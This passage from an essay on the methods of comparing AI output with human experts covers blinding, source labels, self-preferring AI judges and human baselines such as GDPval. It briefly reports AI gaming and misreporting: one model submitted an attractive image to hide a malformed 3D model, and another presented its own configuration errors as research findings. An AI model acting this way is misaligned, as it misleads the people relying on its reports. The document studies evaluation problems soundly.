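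The same trade-off appears among automatic review tools. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where several of the researchers work, reports that 95.5% of its own tool's criticisms were good, compared with 59.8% and 57.6% for two rivals. But its tool made only 4.7 criticisms per paper, while the rivals made 11.1 and 18.6. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4.5 good criticisms per paper for the CMU tool and 6.6 and 10.7 for the rivals. Evaluators should report both the share and the number of good criticisms, or ask both sides for the same number of criticisms.

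Judging whole reviews also changes the result. GPT-5.2 had a clear lead when the scientists graded criticisms one at a time, but CMU reports that it matched or exceeded the top-rated human on only 48.6% of papers when whole reviews were judged.

#### What separate grades leave out

Splitting up the reviews let Kim and colleagues measure how far reviewers repeat one another, which overall ratings would miss. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had raised. A journal might therefore gain a good deal by adding one AI reviewer but much less by adding a second.

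Grading each claim separately can still miss whether a reviewer focused on the right part of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 conference papers and found that recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix. Human reviewers drew 8.4% of theirs from it and focused on the presentation and the core idea. The models often criticised fine technical details that were not central to the paper. Each criticism could be correct and well supported, yet a review made up of them might never discuss whether the main argument works. Rating the significance of each criticism helps only if graders judge it against the whole paper.

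The charity would face a similar problem if it graded its replies sentence by sentence. Suppose the model gives a tenant nine correct pieces of advice and wrongly tells her she can ignore a court date, while an adviser gives four correct pieces and one harmlessly outdated telephone number. The model scores 90% and the adviser 80%, but only the model's reply could lead to the tenant losing her home. The charity would have to weight each error by its consequences and have someone check the complete reply for missing advice.

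## Blinding, source labels and biased judges

Judges can still be biased when the texts have been matched or rewritten. Researchers usually hide each text's source so that judges' opinions of AI can't affect their ratings, but judges may still be able to tell from the writing that a model produced it.

### Judges who recognise the source

Blinding failed almost completely in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the study in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advice on medicines. The researchers deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", put the two answers to each of 70 questions in random order and labelled them A and B. The three evaluators still identified the chatbot's answer in 98.6%, 100% and 100% of cases, and they preferred the physician's answer in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100%.

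The researchers concede that this may have led to confirmation bias. The size of any bias can't be estimated from the data, because there were hardly any unrecognised answers to compare with the recognised ones. The evaluators reported factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the physicians', but they may have searched harder for errors in answers they knew were a chatbot's. Some of the errors are beyond dispute, however, such as the chatbot's description of Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' lead was therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The chatbot was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

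Recognition was much weaker in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues, 2026). A data management plan explains how a research project will store and share its data. Twenty-one experts, many of them data librarians, each read three plans: a human-written sample provided by the US National Institutes of Health, one by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one by Meta's Llama 3.3. They rated each plan and then guessed whether a person or a model had written it.

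| Plan | Experts who thought a person wrote it | Experts satisfied or very satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Human | 14 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Only three experts recognised that GPT-4.1's plan came from a model, but beliefs about the source could still have affected the ratings. Most of the experts thought a person had written the plan, so any prejudice against AI would have helped GPT-4.1.

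### Measuring blinding

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients may work out whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. Trial researchers therefore often ask participants to guess, and summarise the guesses with a blinding index. Heejung Bang and colleagues introduced a widely used one in 2004. Applied to texts from one source, it is:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

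The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 on average if everyone guesses at random. For the chatbot's answers about medicines, the three evaluators' indices were 0.97, 1 and 1. For the data management plans, the index was −0.71 for GPT-4.1, 0.33 for the human plans and 0.43 for Llama.

When judges see one text at a time, researchers should calculate the index separately for each source. A judge who calls every text human would score 1 on the human texts and −1 on the model's, and the average of 0 would wrongly suggest random guessing.

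#### Why guesses depend on quality

Judges can guess who wrote a text from how good it is. In the data management study, the more experts a plan satisfied, the more experts attributed it to a person. Perhaps the experts assumed that a good plan must be human, or perhaps they gave higher ratings to plans they already thought were human. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since two rankings of three plans would agree by chance one time in six.

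Suppose the housing charity's judges can't recognise machine prose at all. They prefer the model's reply for 70 of 100 letters, and always guess that the adviser wrote the reply they prefer. They will be right about the source 30 times and wrong 70 times, which gives an index of −0.4. If they instead always guess that the model wrote the reply they prefer, the index is +0.4, even though their preferences are the same and they still can't recognise machine prose.

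If the charity kept only the pairs in which the judge guessed wrongly, on the grounds that blinding worked there, it would introduce another form of post-treatment bias, because the guess depends on both source and quality. It would keep exactly the 70 pairs that the model won in the first case, for a win rate of 100%, and the 30 pairs that the model lost in the second, for a win rate of 0%.

It is safer to ask a separate group of readers to guess the source without rating the replies. This measures how recognisable the replies are, but not whether the judges recognised them. The charity can also ask its own judges to guess after they have finished all their ratings, giving them a "don't know" option and asking for their reasons. A judge who mentions em dashes probably guessed from style, while one who mentions a wrong court deadline guessed from quality.

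Even a perfect measure of how well judges recognise the source would not show how that recognition affected their ratings. The diabetes specialists in Guo and colleagues' study usually recognised the source, and they still rated the AI system well above their colleagues. Measuring the effect of belief requires an experiment that changes what judges believe about the source.

### Swapping labels on the same text

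Researchers can estimate the effect of a source label by showing different groups of judges the same texts with true labels, false labels or no labels. Every group reads the same texts, so differences in the writing cannot explain differences in ratings between groups.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two versions better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

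| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Both groups favoured whichever version had the human label, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for the AI models. The swap changes both labels at once, so the last column combines the benefit of being labelled human with the harm of being labelled AI. A charity would use labels without names or descriptions, which might also have a smaller effect. The human label named Queneau and his translator, so readers may have deferred to a famous writer rather than to people in general. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but they tested only the AI models.

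A second experiment had 14 AI models judge versions written by all 14. Swapping the labels raised the selection of AI versions by 25.8 percentage points, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4's writing. The models' explanations for their choices also changed with the labels. In 32.5% of cases, a model chose a different text when the labels were swapped. In one of the first experiment's dialect exercises, the models picked GPT-4's imitation of Cockney in 9 of 39 trials with true labels and 35 of 39 with false ones. They praised Wright's phonetic spelling when it had the human label but criticised it as "nearly incomprehensible" when it had the AI label.

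#### Which text is better

A label experiment can't show which text is better. The 13.7-point difference would be the same if people had chosen GPT-4's version 20% of the time with true labels and 33.7% with swapped labels, or 80% and 93.7%. Haverals and Martin say they were not asking which version was better.

Averaging the true-label and swapped-label conditions shows which text readers prefer when the labels are balanced. By this measure, people chose GPT-4's text 54.7% of the time, close to the 55.3% without labels. These figures measure preference, and judging quality requires another standard. One exercise has such a standard because it forbids the letter "e". Wright's translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials with true labels and 64% with swapped ones, so the false label led them to overlook errors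 that anyone could count. People chose it 39% of the time with true labels and 18% with swapped ones, but each group had only about 30 people, so that difference could be due to chance.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) had raters judge more practical writing, including summaries and persuasive texts, both blind and with manipulated labels. Without labels, the raters had little preference between human and AI text. Such a near-tie makes the effect of labels easy to see, but it could mean either that the texts were equally good or that the raters couldn't tell good from bad.

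A label effect can also be reasonable rather than prejudiced. A tenant who knows that models sometimes invent deadlines has reason to trust a reply less when it is labelled as model-written, because she can't check the deadline herself. A literary reader who has both passages in front of her needs the label less. The charity could reduce the reasonable part of the effect by telling readers that a solicitor has checked every reply.

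#### Believed and actual authorship

Ruben and colleagues applied the same idea to the medical answers from the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. Each participant read one answer, by a physician or the chatbot, and a label that attributed it to one or the other. The four groups gave these average ratings for empathy, out of 5:

| Actual author | Told it was a physician | Told it was a chatbot | Effect of the physician label |
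|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |

The chatbot's answers scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. The physician label added about 0.3 points, and the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on who had really written the answer. The chatbot's answers therefore scored highest when readers thought a physician had written them. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

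The label effect was less than a third of the difference between the texts, so prejudice against AI would have reduced the chatbot's lead but not eliminated it. With true labels, the chatbot would have led by 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58), compared with an average of 1.02 points when both texts had the same label.

The experiment has a weakness that the charity should avoid. The researchers recruited 2,484 people but analysed only 1,454, partly because they excluded anyone who misreported the author they had been told about. That left 978 people with the physician label and 476 with the chatbot label. If half the recruits were assigned to each label, about 79% of the physician group remained but only 38% of the chatbot group. The people who remained in the chatbot group may have been more attentive, or more willing to believe that a chatbot was answering. This is post-treatment bias again, and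 the estimate of 0.3 points could be too high or too low. Analysing everyone who was randomised would avoid the problem, though it would probably understate the effect of belief because some participants hadn't noticed the label.

### Experts and general readers

Judges who don't know the source of the texts can still disagree about which is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short literary passages by AI models with passages by 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors in up to 450 words. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 a passage, which makes this a more demanding human baseline than a hurried forum post.

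The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then judged which passage in each pair was better written and, separately, which was closer to the celebrated author's style. The writers never judged their own passages. None of the readers knew the sources.

In the first comparison, the models received only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table converts the study's odds ratios into the AI's win rate.

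| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios look more extreme than these win rates because they divide the AI's odds of winning by the human's odds. Trained writers' ratio for the prompted AI's quality was 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate of 26.5% (odds of 0.36 for the AI and 2.77 for the human). Mistakenly treating 0.13 as the AI's odds of winning would give a win rate of only about 12%.

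A study using only general readers would have reported that prompted AI wrote slightly better than the professionals, and one using only trained writers would have reported the reverse. The general readers also agreed with one another barely more than chance on the quality of the prompted passages (Fleiss' kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers). A win rate of 57% can therefore come from readers with very different tastes.

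Despite their expertise, the trained writers may have favoured writing that resembled their own, because they had written the human passages and knew the kind of work their peers produce. Which group is the better judge depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. General readers' judgements matter more to a publisher forecasting sales, but judging a literary prize requires people who notice clichés.

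The division also appears in medicine. Ruben and colleagues cite a small study in which 17 patients rated answers about rheumatology from a chatbot and from physicians about the same, but four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. The charity could ask tenants whether a reply is clear and kind, and solicitors whether it is legally correct.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning made both groups of readers more likely to prefer the AI's writing. The choice of authors doesn't explain the reversal, because when the researchers compared results within each author, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate for the median author by 34 points for style and 13 points for quality. Part of the change could still reflect the different sets of authors and models, since the prompted passages covered 50 authors and came from three models.

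Fine-tuning also made the passages much harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers disliked prompted passages with high detection scores, while general readers' preferences hardly varied with the scores. After fine-tuning, this negative relationship largely disappeared.

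In the prompted comparison, Pangram gave nearly all the AI passages high scores and the human passages low ones, so its score was almost the same variable as source. Moving from the lowest score to the highest multiplied trained writers' odds of choosing a passage by about 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality, the same odds ratios as for source. The analysis therefore mostly measured their preference for human passages a second time, and it doesn't show that they recognised AI prose and marked it down.

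The researchers then asked which features of the writing could explain the relationship. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of it before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Three features together accounted for about a quarter before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning caused the reversal by removing quirks such as clichés. That is plausible, but most of the relationship remains unexplained. A cliché may also lower a rating because the reader takes it as a sign of AI, or simply because the reader thinks it is bad writing. The researchers didn't ask readers to guess the source, so they can't separate these two explanations.

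An experiment could separate readers' dislike of clichés from their bias against text they suspect an AI wrote. Researchers could add clichés to a random half of the human passages and tell every reader, truthfully, that a person wrote them all. If readers still rated the altered passages lower, the penalty would be for the clichés themselves.

### AI judges and self-preference

Many evaluations now use language models as judges because they are cheap and can read thousands of texts. A model that judges its own answers against another's may favour its own, which researchers call self-preference. But a good model should often choose its own answers, because if they are better than a weaker model's on 90% of questions, a perfect judge would choose them 90% of the time.

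In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries correlated with how much they favoured them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that early work of this kind did not separate self-preference from the quality of the texts. Summaries have no answer key, so a model that favours its own may be biased or may have written the better ones.

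#### Questions with objective answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers called self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer was right and the other wrong, and harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other right.

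Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, two of the largest models were correct about 95% to 97% of the time when they chose their own. But when Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models, was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct on 950 of 1,000 problems, and it chooses that answer on 930 of them. On the other 50, it wrongly chooses its own answer 43 times. Its self-preference is legitimate in 930 of 973 cases, or 96%, but it still favours itself in 86% of the cases where its answer is wrong.

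#### Replacing the judge's own answer

The 86% may still not be a preference for the model's own work. A model that gets a problem wrong probably can't judge other answers to it well either, and might choose the same wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

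The better answer is the same in both comparisons, and only the excess counts as self-preference. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a panel of other AI models decides which answers are worse.

On a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 points more often than it chose another model's worse answers. Gemma-2-9B chose its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than another model's. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models'. About half of the self-preference results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost statistical significance.

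They also found little evidence that reasoning step by step before a verdict reduces the remaining bias, although Chen and colleagues had found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Both results can hold if reasoning helps a judge solve the problem, which reduces wrong verdicts whoever wrote the answers.

The replacement test can show whether a model favours itself over other models, but not whether it favours models over people. Both worse answers come from models, so a general bias toward machine prose would affect both and cancel out.

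#### A shared taste for AI text

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; journal version 2025), Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models favor AI-written text. They collected human descriptions of products, research papers and films, and had five models describe the same items. Each model then chose between a human description and an AI one, without labels and in both orders. People made some of the same choices, and the researchers counted a model as biased only if it chose AI text more often than people did.

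GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of comparisons when AI models were the judges, depending on the model, but only 36% when humans were. This suggests that AI judges have different tastes from people, but it doesn't by itself show which judges were right. Human judges may dislike machine prose, and the study would need to rule that out before treating them as a neutral standard of quality. The models might also have noticed useful details that people skimmed over. A stronger test would count the correct facts in each description, or check which descriptions led to purchases that buyers were happy with.

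Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. Each of the five models compared human descriptions with its own and with those of the other four. On products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over the human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would very probably have detected an advantage of five points, but it could easily have missed one of three.

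The order of the texts mattered far more in some cases. One judge chose the first text 11% of the time in one set of comparisons, and another chose it 92% of the time in a different set. Showing each pair in both orders stops this position bias from favouring either source, but it also pulls the measured preference towards 50%, so a judge that always picks the first text will appear to have no preference about the writing.

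Żatuchin contrasts these results with an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The advantage for a model's own passage was about 15 points. But a model's own passage also tends to state what the model already believes, so the model may have relied on the passage because it agreed with the content. The product descriptions avoid this confound because the human and AI versions describe the same item from the same facts.

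It is less clear why AI judges share this preference. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever wrote it. In another study he cites, rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Many models may therefore favor machine prose because they all find its style predictable.

Using a judge from another developer, as King and Worthington did, is therefore only a partial safeguard in a human–model comparison.

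AI judges' preference for AI text also depends on the task and the labels. In the literary experiment, AI judges chose the unlabelled AI versions in only 49.4% of comparisons, and correctly labelling those versions as AI reduced this to 29.8%. An AI judge can thus favour AI text when the source is hidden and penalise it when the source is visible. Researchers should remove names from the files they give AI judges, as they would for human judges, and report unlabelled results separately from any labelled ones.

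#### Newer models and realistic work

These studies mostly tested older models. Researchers could test newer ones for self-preference on tasks that people still do better than models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applies the standards it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met those standards.

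If Epoch's assessment is right and a model preferred its own output to staff work that did meet the standard, quality couldn't explain the preference. The model could still be favoring either its own work or AI work in general, a preference that models share. To tell which, Epoch could also have each model compare the same staff work with another model's output of similar quality. This would extend Roytburg and colleagues' replacement test to human work.

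Realistic tasks also give a judge more opportunities to be misled by appearances. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design task in which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, although its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The center built an AI judge that opens both the human's and the AI's files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, but the center still considers human judges necessary.

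The charity could use an AI judge for its thousands of old replies if solicitors first marked a random sample for legal errors, without knowing the source of each reply. It should then compare the AI judge's mistakes on human and model replies separately. Suppose the judge agrees with the solicitors on 85% of pairs. Its mistakes would mostly add noise if they favoured each source equally often, but if nearly all of them favoured the model, they could raise the model's win rate from 50% to about 65%.

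## Expert baselines: skill, effort, time and tools

A comparison can mislead readers about what people can do even if the judges are fair or an answer key replaces them. In the housing charity's benchmark, 15 solicitors averaged 70% on 60 questions about housing law. That score reflects what those solicitors did with the pay, time and books they had. With a free afternoon and a law library, they might have averaged 85%, and a model scoring 80% would have been behind them instead of ahead.

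Benchmark reports often omit details about how their human baselines were measured. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of human baselines for questions about images, audited 101 benchmark reports. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. One other report gave the screen resolution, which affects whether people can see the details they need to answer a question.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist of recommendations drawn from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. According to the paper's plain-language summary, most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many used too few people, or in effect gave people and models different tasks.

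The checklist covers a baseline's design, recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation. Its items include whether people and models answered the same questions, which population the participants represent, how many took part, and how uncertain the results are. A poor result on the checklist means readers can't tell whether the human score is right, but it doesn't prove the score wrong, because a study can fall short on some items simply by not reporting what it did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly asks evaluators to report how they recruited participants and what resources the participants had.

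### Who the people are

"Human-level" can refer to very different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study comparing a model with people in general. But most of these adults would be guessing at the charity's questions, so a model could easily beat them without being fit to advise a tenant.

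*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used 300 senior medical students who had completed formal psychiatry training. Each student answered about 35 of the 1,737 questions, giving six answers per question, and the baseline was the average share of correct answers. The study describes this baseline as the performance of the average senior medical student, so a model that beats it may still do no better than a psychiatrist.

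Experts' specialisms also need to match the task. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, matched each expert's field to the questions. About 74% of its experts had doctorates, but a doctorate in chemistry helps little with a question about cell biology. If seven of the charity's 15 solicitors had specialised in tax, the group's average would be a poor measure of how housing solicitors perform.

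### Pay, preparation and practice

Unlike a model, a person may put less effort into the last questions of a long test than the first. Suppose a solicitor gets 75% of multiple-choice questions right when she tries and 25% when she guesses. If she is paid a flat fee, tries on 40 questions and guesses on the last 20, she scores 58%. With the same legal knowledge, she might have scored up to 17 points higher if she had been offered a bonus for each correct answer.

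*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, gave its human participants unusually thorough preparation. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. They knew only the general problem while they read. The preparation let them refresh their knowledge, which is reasonable when the model has already been trained on much of the published research.

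Practice can also distort comparisons within a study. The experts in *SciPredict* answered its questions once, then again after reading background notes, to match how the researchers tested the models. But the second round gave the experts another chance to think about the questions. A model that starts each round afresh cannot build on its earlier answer, so the experts could improve more than the model without making better use of the notes.

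### Averages and best attempts

At least two experts attempted each task in *TasteVal*, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the better of two attempts will average 65.6 and the best of four 70.3. A model that averages 63 over single attempts would beat the average expert but usually lose to the better of two.

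The same arithmetic applies when a model gets several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best one. This is fair only if a user could also tell which attempt was best. A programmer can run four versions of a program and keep the fastest, but a tenant with four letters of advice can't easily tell which one is legally correct, so scoring the best of four would overstate how much the model helps her.

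### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity that someone has, from performance, what they show in a particular test. A solicitor who knows the law but misreads the answer sheet is competent but performs badly. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, argues that researchers have neglected this distinction when comparing people with machines. He calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which try to remove superficial constraints on either side before anyone infers a difference in ability.

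Lampinen (2022), in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, found that more equal conditions reversed an earlier result. Previous research had found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses more reliably than language models did, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the human training, they consistently outperformed the people. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that people may have started at around chance on the hardest sentences.

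One response is to make conditions identical. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends that people and models get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The difficulty is that identical conditions can burden one side more than the other. Here are two invented sets of results for the charity's benchmark:

| Conditions for both sides | Solicitors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No reference material | 70% | 80% |
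| Law library and web search | 92% | 88% |

Within each row, the solicitors and the model work under the same conditions, but the two rows have opposite results. Solicitors normally look up the law, so a closed-book test removes part of their usual method. A model loses less because it absorbed much of the same material in training. The closed-book result supports a claim about what each side knows from memory, but a claim about who answers better with normal resources needs the open-book result.

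Testing models under exactly the same conditions as people can also be unfair to the models. *CogArena* (2026) puts AI agents through behavioural experiments originally run on people, some of which have deadlines. A deadline that tests a person's attention might mainly test how quickly an agent's software responds. *CogArena* turned the deadlines off for agents, but then no agent could run out of time, so two of the measures had the same value in every agent session and could not distinguish between agents.

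It also took its human figures from earlier studies, so the people and the agents may have done different tasks under the same name. The pictures in its visual recognition task are probably easier to recognise than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably do better on them than the old baseline suggests. The comparison would then overstate how well the agents perform relative to people. The planned remedy is to test people on the same platform as the agents.

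Equal conditions are therefore a means to a fair comparison, and sometimes they serve that purpose poorly. Evaluators who use unequal conditions should state what the humans and models each received and why, and ideally report results under more than one set of conditions.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work with 220 public tasks, uses one of the strongest human baselines. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals build tasks from work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and other people reviewed each task an average of about five times.

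The expert selected a piece of work they knew well, which gives the human side an advantage. A randomly chosen accountant or nurse might have done worse on the same request. But the expert may have produced the original under ordinary deadlines, without expecting it to be compared with anything.

The human working times are less reliable than the deliverables. Experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked them for errors. The average is 404 minutes in the cost analysis but 9.5 hours in the summary of task characteristics, and the median is five hours.

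#### How the experts graded

Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, much longer than judges spend in most preference tests, so the graders were more likely to notice errors in content as well as appearance.

They still often disagreed. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other did not. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. To see what such disagreement could do to a win rate, suppose that one deliverable in every pair really is better and that each expert independently picks the wrong one 17.6% of the time:

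agreement: 0.824² + 0.176² = 71%

measured win rate if the model is better on 90% of tasks: 0.9 × 0.824 + 0.1 × 0.176 = 76%

measured win rate if it is better on 30% of tasks: 0.3 × 0.824 + 0.7 × 0.176 = 37%

Random errors pull both figures towards 50%, making a strong model and a weak one look more alike. But if the experts disagreed because they wanted different things from a deliverable, there may be no single correct win rate.

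The results depend on who grades the work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to assess GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. These experts preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of ratings and judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Most often, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

#### Style and format

GDPval did not rewrite the deliverables or adjust win rates for style or length, so its win rates measure a total effect, including layout. This is appropriate for professional work, because layout affects how easily a client can read the slides.

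GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other models lost most often because they had not followed instructions. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. The prompt did not change GPT-5's professional knowledge, so a reader who took the first score as a measure of that knowledge would have underestimated it.

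#### Speed and later scores

GPT-5 completed the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but this compares finished files of unequal quality. For a professional who tries the model once and redoes any work that isn't good enough, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time as:

model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

If the model takes about 4.5 minutes on average, the review 109 and the expert 404, and the model's win rate is 39%, the average total is about 360 minutes. The professional would work only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. This estimate assumes that losing outputs save no time, though most could probably be repaired.

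Earlier in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9%, and models have advanced considerably since then. By October 2026, one group of researchers was comparing a model with experts who also use AI, which is a harder human baseline.

### When the human baseline includes AI

*Joules-to-GDP* compared the output of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, with two human deliverables for each of the 220 tasks, one by an expert working without AI and one by an expert working with it. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted work. Experts with AI took about 23% less time than those without it.

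An AI judge made these comparisons. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons and, like other AI judges, may favour text that a model helped to write, so the true drop in GLM 5.2's success could be smaller. But the result shows that a claim such as "the model matches professionals" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the professionals had access to AI.

Undisclosed use is a more serious problem because readers don't know which comparison they are seeing. Suppose a model beats unaided experts on 60% of tasks and experts with AI on 30%. If a third of the supposedly unaided experts secretly use AI, the measured win rate will be:

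2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%

If undisclosed AI use raised the experts' scores to the model's level, the study would report that the model only matched unaided experts when it was ahead of them. Undisclosed use could also lower the baseline, for instance if careless participants paste in a weak model's wrong answers.

Participants in baselines collected online may realistically use a language model to do the task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used one when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The sample was small, and the tools have become much better and more common since. Paying people by the task increases the temptation, because a participant who uses a model can finish sooner.

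Supervision helps, and the psychiatry study combined supervised paper tests with an online platform. In *TasteVal*, people and the AI systems under test used the same coding model, Claude Opus 4.8, but people could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Sharing a coding model keeps differences in programming skill from obscuring differences in judgement, provided that participants obey the restriction on other AI use. The control group in a trial of AI access can also break a rule against using AI.

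### Epoch AI's staff standard

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work and compares their output with a standard instead of another person's output. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks included designing graphics and analysing data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee.

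Graders found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. One such error can ruin a report that meets most of the other criteria.

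In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark rank doesn't show that a model can work to an employer's standard.

These results seem to conflict with GDPval, where a model had won or tied most comparisons with professionals a year earlier, but the two evaluations measure different things. GDPval tests whether a model's deliverable is at least as good as a professional's, and its requests include the full context. Epoch tests whether the work is good enough to use without changes, and its models have to find much of the context themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

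Epoch's standard also doesn't measure how its employees perform. A new employee's first draft might fail some of the criteria too, and colleagues would normally comment on it before publication. To get a human baseline, Epoch could have several employees attempt the same tasks once without help, mix their work with the models', and have graders score everything blind.

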